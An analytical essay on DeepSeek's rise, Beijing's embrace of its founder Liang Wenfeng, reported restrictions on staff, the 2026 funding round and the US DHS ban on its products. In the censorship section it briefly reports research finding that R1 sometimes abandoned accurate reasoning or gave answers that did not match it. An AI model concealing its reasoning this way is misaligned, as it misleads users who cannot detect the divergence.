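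Some of the events Scanlon cited happened too late to support her argument. The Bank of China announced its plan to put 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) into the AI industry on 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1. Scanlon also cited Liang's meeting with Premier Li Qiang as a sign that Beijing had already recognised DeepSeek's importance. She dated it to early 2024, but it took place on the day of R1's release. The invitation shows that officials knew about Liang before he was widely known, but not that they had been cultivating him for a year.

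Scanlon is more persuasive about indirect help. China's national research programmes had given out $3 billion, and the second-largest recipient was Zhejiang University, where Liang studied. This public funding trains people whom private companies can later hire. That does not contradict Tan's claim that DeepSeek received no direct state support, because Tan was writing about the company's own funding. Scanlon also listed serious defects in the system, including wasted investment and sudden crackdowns that make it hard for companies to plan.

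INSEAD Knowledge emphasised competition among Chinese companies, which can be fierce. More than 200 brands were making electric vehicles. Competition explains cheap cars better than it explains DeepSeek, which had a patient owner and no urgent need for customers. DeepSeek itself helped start the price war among Chinese AI companies, which followed the release of its V2 model. In Fortune, the economist Keyu Jin suggested that Chinese innovators may focus on solving particular problems rather than on "breakthrough, systemwide thinking", and can therefore offer advanced technology at an affordable price. That describes DeepSeek's memory-saving methods quite well, though Liang wanted to do breakthrough research.

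### Universities and talent

*DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* (2025), a 9 February opinion piece in Hu's old newspaper, Global Times, credited Chinese education for DeepSeek's success. It described a team of fewer than 140 people with an average age of about 28, nearly all educated in China and mainly from Tsinghua, Peking University, Sun Yat-sen University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. It argued that this showed two decades of spending on universities had paid off and critical thinking had replaced rote learning. It conceded that Silicon Valley still had more capital, better infrastructure and a greater appetite for risk.

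DeepSeek's researchers were mostly homegrown, although Zegart and Johnston's data cast some doubt on claims that all of them were. Their success shows that Chinese universities can train excellent AI researchers, but not that ordinary Chinese schools have given up rote learning. A company that accepts only gold medallists selects people who would stand out under almost any system.

The New York Times considered the same question the next day in "What DeepSeek's Success Says About China's Ability to Nurture Talent", which Malaysia's The Star reprinted as *Brainpower or state control?* (2025). The article gave better evidence for the strength of Chinese education than Global Times had. In 2020 China produced more than four times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States. By 2022 nearly half of the world's top AI researchers had earned their undergraduate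 degrees in China, compared with about 18% in the United States, though most top researchers still worked in the United States. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, saw no big gap between the two countries in education and thought other factors held China back. The article identified these as companies' demand for quick results and the Party's readiness to crack down on private business, which is close to what Yuan had argued in 2023.

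Moon of Alabama's *China Urged To End Successful Policies* (2025), a post on a political blog, called the article "somewhat racist" for claiming that China could not turn talent into innovation, and cited international patent figures as a rebuttal. The complaint is partly justified by the article's subheading, which suggested that "cultural and political factors" might explain why China "hasn't been known for innovation." But the body of the article blamed companies and the government, not Chinese people, and the number of patents a country files is a poor measure of how original they are. Yuan did not write the article, so the criticism does not apply to her.

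### One company and a whole country

After R1, it was no longer reasonable to maintain that a team in China, made up largely of people educated there, could not do original work in AI. But a single example does not establish how often such teams do original work, or which of DeepSeek's many peculiarities made the difference. People studied DeepSeek because it had succeeded, and if other small Chinese laboratories with flat management and rich owners had failed, hardly anyone would have written essays about them.

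Tan asked whether DeepSeek was "the exception or the new rule". Tan thought it too early to treat one success as a vindication of China's whole innovation system, and doubted that the system could reproduce the conditions behind that success.

Later events suggest that DeepSeek was less exceptional than it looked. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), described a diverse group of Chinese developers releasing models with open weights. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, took first place in the company Arena's ranking of models' ability to program the visible parts of websites and apps. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, said the model might be "the single biggest release of the year", according to Fortune (2026).

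Moonshot, by contrast, raised money from outside investors, including Alibaba, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon. So a Chinese laboratory could succeed without a hedge fund or a founder educated entirely in China. But Moonshot's success was not wholly independent of DeepSeek, which had published its methods. Moonshot's earlier K2 model used much the same design as DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek may have made it easier for more ordinary companies to succeed.

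### Would the Party interfere?

Two other New York Times articles from those weeks, neither written by Yuan, are easy to confuse with her column because copies circulate without bylines. *Who Is the Founder of the A.I. Start-Up DeepSeek?*, published on 29 January, profiled Liang as an entrepreneur who had already made his name in finance before DeepSeek. It focused more on his career than on what his success meant for China.

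The other was a New York Times article about whether the Communist Party would try to control DeepSeek, which the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity reprinted on 5 February. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that Beijing regulates AI according to how strong it feels. He said it eased regulation after ChatGPT because it feared falling behind, which gave companies such as DeepSeek room to grow. He thought renewed confidence could therefore be a "double-edged sword", because the Party's basic instinct was to control, and officials who believed in Chinese AI again might find it hard not to intervene.

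In 2023, Yuan had described how political control holds companies back. Sheehan added a reason why control might tighten just when a company does well. His argument also suggests that obscurity was an advantage DeepSeek could enjoy only once. Tan wondered whether Liang would now be treated as a national hero or disappear from public view for months, as Jack Ma had.

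## The February 2025 column and what followed, to December 2026

On 17 February 2025 Liang joined some of China's most prominent entrepreneurs, mostly from technology and advanced manufacturing, at a symposium with Xi Jinping. The Hong Kong stock market rose to a three-year high. The New York Times published Yuan's column about the meeting, *Is Xi’s Sudden Embrace of Business for Real?* (2025), that week. The Japan Times ran it on 24 February under a one-line summary of her main worry, that Beijing could meddle more in companies "in the name of supporting them."

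State television gave the symposium nearly ten minutes. Yuan described founders who clapped as Xi walked in, took notes while he spoke and lined up afterwards to shake his hand. A couple of them wore the dark zippered windbreaker that Xi favours and officials have copied. Jack Ma, the first target of the tech crackdown, also attended. Xi told the entrepreneurs to see themselves as "builders of socialism with Chinese characteristics" and to innovate independently. A venture capitalist told Yuan that the symposium felt like a teacher lecturing students, and that the stock market's reaction was far too optimistic.

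### Why executives were pleased and nervous

Business people still had reason to welcome the meeting. According to the state broadcaster, private companies produce more than 60% of China's economic output and provide over 80% of urban jobs. A man who employs thousands of people told Yuan that "China's economy will be gone" without entrepreneurs, so the Party had to treat them better for its own sake.

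Confidence was also an economic problem. In an analysis published that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a loop in the housing market. People whose savings shrank stopped buying homes, which pushed prices down and shrank their savings further. The proposed way out was to revive the confidence of households and companies. A friendly gesture from Xi might therefore help even without a new policy, if people believed it.

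Many did not know whether to believe it. One social media user asked whether China was now like Shanghai in 1949, just before the Communist Party nationalised private business, or like Shenzhen in 1979, when market reforms began. Another replied that nobody knew, probably including many of the senior leaders in the room. Yuan summed up Xi's economic thinking as a bigger role for the state and a smaller one for the market, and saw little sign that he had changed his mind.

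Xu Chenggang, the Stanford economist she had cited in 2023, told her that Xi called the meeting because DeepSeek had achieved much more than his own top-down approach. Xu is a critic of Xi and was inferring his motive from outside. Xu thought the good news might help China avoid a serious crisis and settle into a slower decline, but he did not expect AI to fix the underlying weakness in demand. It could increase supply by making companies more efficient, which would worsen the imbalance.

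Yuan, who had written in 2023 about the state punishing successful companies, now also worried about the state helping them. Within weeks, China's three big telecom operators, its state power utility and its major oil companies had announced partnerships with DeepSeek, as had Tencent and Baidu. Some provinces planned to build DeepSeek's models into government services. Jielin Dong, who studies China's tech industry, predicted "the destruction of other Chinese A.I. language models" as money and customers went to DeepSeek. The founder of another AI start-up also expected DeepSeek to divert funding.

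The venture capitalist worried about DeepSeek itself, saying that Liang was now spending his time at political meetings and "pleasing officials high and low." This is the column's most specific claim about harm to the company, and it rests on one anonymous source. The Indian newspaper DT Next ran a shorter version of Yuan's column that left out this claim and everything about the partnerships.

Yuan ended the column with a comic video sketch on WeChat that soon disappeared. In it, a businessman tells a Ming dynasty official to "just leave it alone" when the official asks how to bring some life to the market.

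### The rush to adopt DeepSeek

By March 2025 companies and government offices across China were racing to install DeepSeek's R1, and people could use it on WeChat and local government websites, according to Sixth Tone (2025). In July the Carnegie Endowment published a history of Chinese AI policy that mentions doctors using DeepSeek to plan treatment and officials using it to look for missing people. The central government was promoting AI+, a campaign to put AI into traditional industries. It was closer to a slogan than a plan, but provinces responded with their own targets. Liaoning, in the industrial north-east, said it would have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

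State-owned companies and local governments, many of them deep in debt, led this rush, partly to attract investment and show Beijing that they were competent. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set national goals of more than 70% AI adoption in six key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to Caixin's *Year in Review* (2026).

Some of this spending was probably wasteful, but it is weak evidence that government support harmed DeepSeek. Because the company publishes its weights, a city government could install R1 on its own machines without taking up any of Liang's time, and local budgets bore most of the cost.

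Dong's prediction about other Chinese models looks wrong, and DeepSeek's published work may have helped its rivals more than its fame hurt them. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but Carnegie attributed investors' caution to slow growth, regulation and geopolitics, and R1 came out three weeks into the quarter. During 2025 ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, overtook DeepSeek's as the most popular AI app in China. In the second half of the year, Alibaba's Qwen models and those of Z.AI, a Beijing company, were regularly among the ten most used on the international marketplace OpenRouter, alongside DeepSeek's.

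### Passports, headhunters and chips

Carnegie's account of how officials treated DeepSeek's staff and investors supports Yuan's worry much better. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. They also told headhunters to stop recruiting its employees. Some employees reportedly had to surrender their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. More generally, the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they revealed sensitive information.

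These reports are second-hand, and neither DeepSeek nor the province has confirmed them. If they are accurate, officials interfered with a company they valued because they were trying to protect it. The ban on headhunting would have helped DeepSeek in the short run, but hurt its employees and any competitor that wanted to hire them. In the long run, such restrictions could make the company less attractive to join. Liang had relied on openness to recruit researchers, and a talented graduate with several offers may not choose a job that requires giving up their passport.

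Sheehan had described a pattern in which Beijing tightens control whenever it feels strong, and Carnegie traced it back to 2017. In earlier periods, the economy boomed when Beijing felt strong and slumped when it felt weak. That changed in 2025, when China had impressive AI companies but a poor economy, so the pattern no longer gave a clear prediction. That may be why officials restricted DeepSeek's people but did not attempt anything like the tech crackdown. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated content, in force from September 2025, is weak evidence of renewed control, since it applied to all services and dealt with a real problem.

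DeepSeek was also short of chips. Carnegie thought this might be delaying R2, the expected successor to R1. Delays would also fit the venture capitalist's worry about Liang's diary, but the shortage is enough to explain them. Washington was largely responsible for the shortage. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing, according to Caixin, even though Washington twice partly relaxed its export controls on condition that the company share revenue with the US government. Telecom and cloud companies ordered from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers instead.

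### Censorship and users abroad

R1 showed users its reasoning as it worked, which exposed the censorship. It sometimes reasoned towards an accurate answer on a forbidden subject, then stopped, deleted everything and gave no answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California gave R1 more than 600 questions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive, as ChinaFile reported. It refused fewer than 2% of them outright, but more than 11% of its answers did not match its own reasoning or the question. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, called this "soft censorship" and worried about it more than about refusals because a reader may not notice it.

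Most foreign users do not seem to mind the censorship. Carl Franzen of the technology site VentureBeat pointed out that businesses want a model to tell customers where their orders are, and have little need to ask it about Taiwan. Those who do mind can run the model on their own computers, which avoids much of the censorship, though some bias from training remains. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity released an altered version of R1 that it said was free of political censorship. By June 2026, start-ups, universities and medium-sized companies around the world were adopting open Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026).

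Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, thinks this attitude is short-sighted. She argues that political censorship changes the data a model learns from, so false information can spread into its answers on other subjects. That is possible, but the damage must be modest so far, because six of the top 20 models in the testing company Artificial Analysis's capability ranking were Chinese when ChinaFile published its article.

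China's censorship rules for chatbots date from 2023, so they did not result from Xi's new warmth. It is more telling that Beijing has not since stopped companies from publishing models with open weights, as a government set on control might have, since anyone can strip the censorship out of them. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang promised that China would be "more open in sharing open-source technology and products." Officials evidently thought influence abroad was worth the risk.

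### Outside money

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next main model, in April 2026. By then it was preparing to give up its policy of taking no outside investment. On 20 May Liang talked to investors for almost four hours, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that the funding round closed in June and raised $7 billion, about 50 billion yuan. The round valued the company at roughly $50 billion and was the largest first financing ever raised by a Chinese tech start-up.

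The newsletter Sinocism published a translation of a Chinese account that lists the main investors.

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| NetEase, a games company | 3 |
| JD.com, an online retailer | 3 |
| IDG Capital, a venture capital firm | 3 |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

The state fund at the bottom of the table matters most for Yuan's argument. It supplied about 2% of the money, which at that valuation would buy only about 0.3% of the company. Liang put in 20 times as much. On these numbers the government was a very minor investor. DeepSeek also had an ordinary reason to raise money, since it was planning a large expansion of its computing capacity. But in China a small stake can still bring influence, as officials' stakes in tech companies had shown during the crackdown.

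Liang told at least one group of investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models and pursuing AGI, and senior managers said research would come before short-term profit. Those promises will be harder to keep with shareholders like Tencent, which sells its own AI products, and harder still if DeepSeek goes public, which it had begun preparing to do by July. Yuan's fear, however, was about the state rather than this kind of market pressure.

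In July a transcript of remarks widely attributed to Liang spread across the Chinese internet. Chinese media, including Yicai, reported that he had talked about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind American AI. Bloomberg did not verify the transcript. DeepSeek then told some prospective investors that it was suspending a second funding round of at least 10 billion yuan. Fan and Li reported that it did so partly because Liang was frustrated by the publicity, and their sources did not suggest that officials had ordered the pause. Still, such remarks are awkward for a man whom state media had presented as proof that American sanctions had failed. He was also now worth $36 billion, more than any other founder of a company that develops AI models, and could no longer expect to go unnoticed.

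According to a reading list in the Hoover Institution's *AI’s Wider Availability Is Good for China*, the Financial Times reported on 21 July that Beijing was consulting companies on ways to stop the West from acquiring advanced technology and star start-ups. Such a policy would fit the earlier reports of investor screening in Zhejiang.

### V4.1 and the American ban

By the autumn of 2026 DeepSeek was releasing V4.1 models. Global Times' editorial *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026) reports that on 17 October one of them, V4.1-Flash-1017, took first place among open models on Code Arena's web development ranking, ahead of some closed American models, including Claude Opus 5. The editorial also confirms that the company still publishes its weights. Its headline claims much more than the ranking supports, because first place among open models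 in one kind of programming does not put DeepSeek ahead of the best American companies in general. But the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that official attention had ruined the company.

An American ban prompted the editorial. On 20 October the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. The order, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations," which could include software that runs the open weights on American servers. It does not apply to agencies' national security systems, private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal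 of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had issued the order almost three months earlier, on 24 July. Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days if, for example, removal would disrupt essential work. Counted from 24 July, that deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. The notice does not say whether a later deadline applies.

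DHS mainly argued that officials who type sensitive material into the app might be handing it to Chinese intelligence, because DeepSeek's servers are in China and Chinese law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems. DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware."

Global Times objected that the charges relied on words like "may" and "might". That objection is fair about the malware but less fair about the data, since DeepSeek states in its own privacy policy that it stores personal data in China. But the data argument does not apply when an American company runs a copy of the model on its own machines, so in those cases DHS needed the weaker argument about malware and other security flaws.

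The DHS order extended a series of narrower bans. The US Commerce Department reportedly barred DeepSeek from its staff's devices in March 2025, according to Global Trade Alert, and a law passed that December targeted its use on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes a similar measure with exceptions for national security work and research. Canada, Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic also restricted DeepSeek on government devices. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The order does not cite that accusation. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the order by accusing Washington of defining national security too broadly.

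Xi's embrace of DeepSeek probably did not cause the ban. DHS described DeepSeek as privately owned and based its case on the reach of Chinese law, which would be the same if Liang had never met Xi. But the symposium, the reported passport rules and the state fund's investment make it harder for DeepSeek to persuade foreign governments that it is independent. Carnegie had warned in 2025 that Chinese companies could lose investment and customers abroad because of the Party's attention.

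### Yuan's later writing

Yuan returned to the subject in her May 2025 column on the "two Chinas", and her view had not changed. The column's gloomy picture of consumer spending matched what Xu had told her in February. According to a copy of her Wikipedia biography, *Yuan Li (journalist)*, her column now appears every two weeks and still covers AI development. She does not appear to have retracted or revised her warning about official support.
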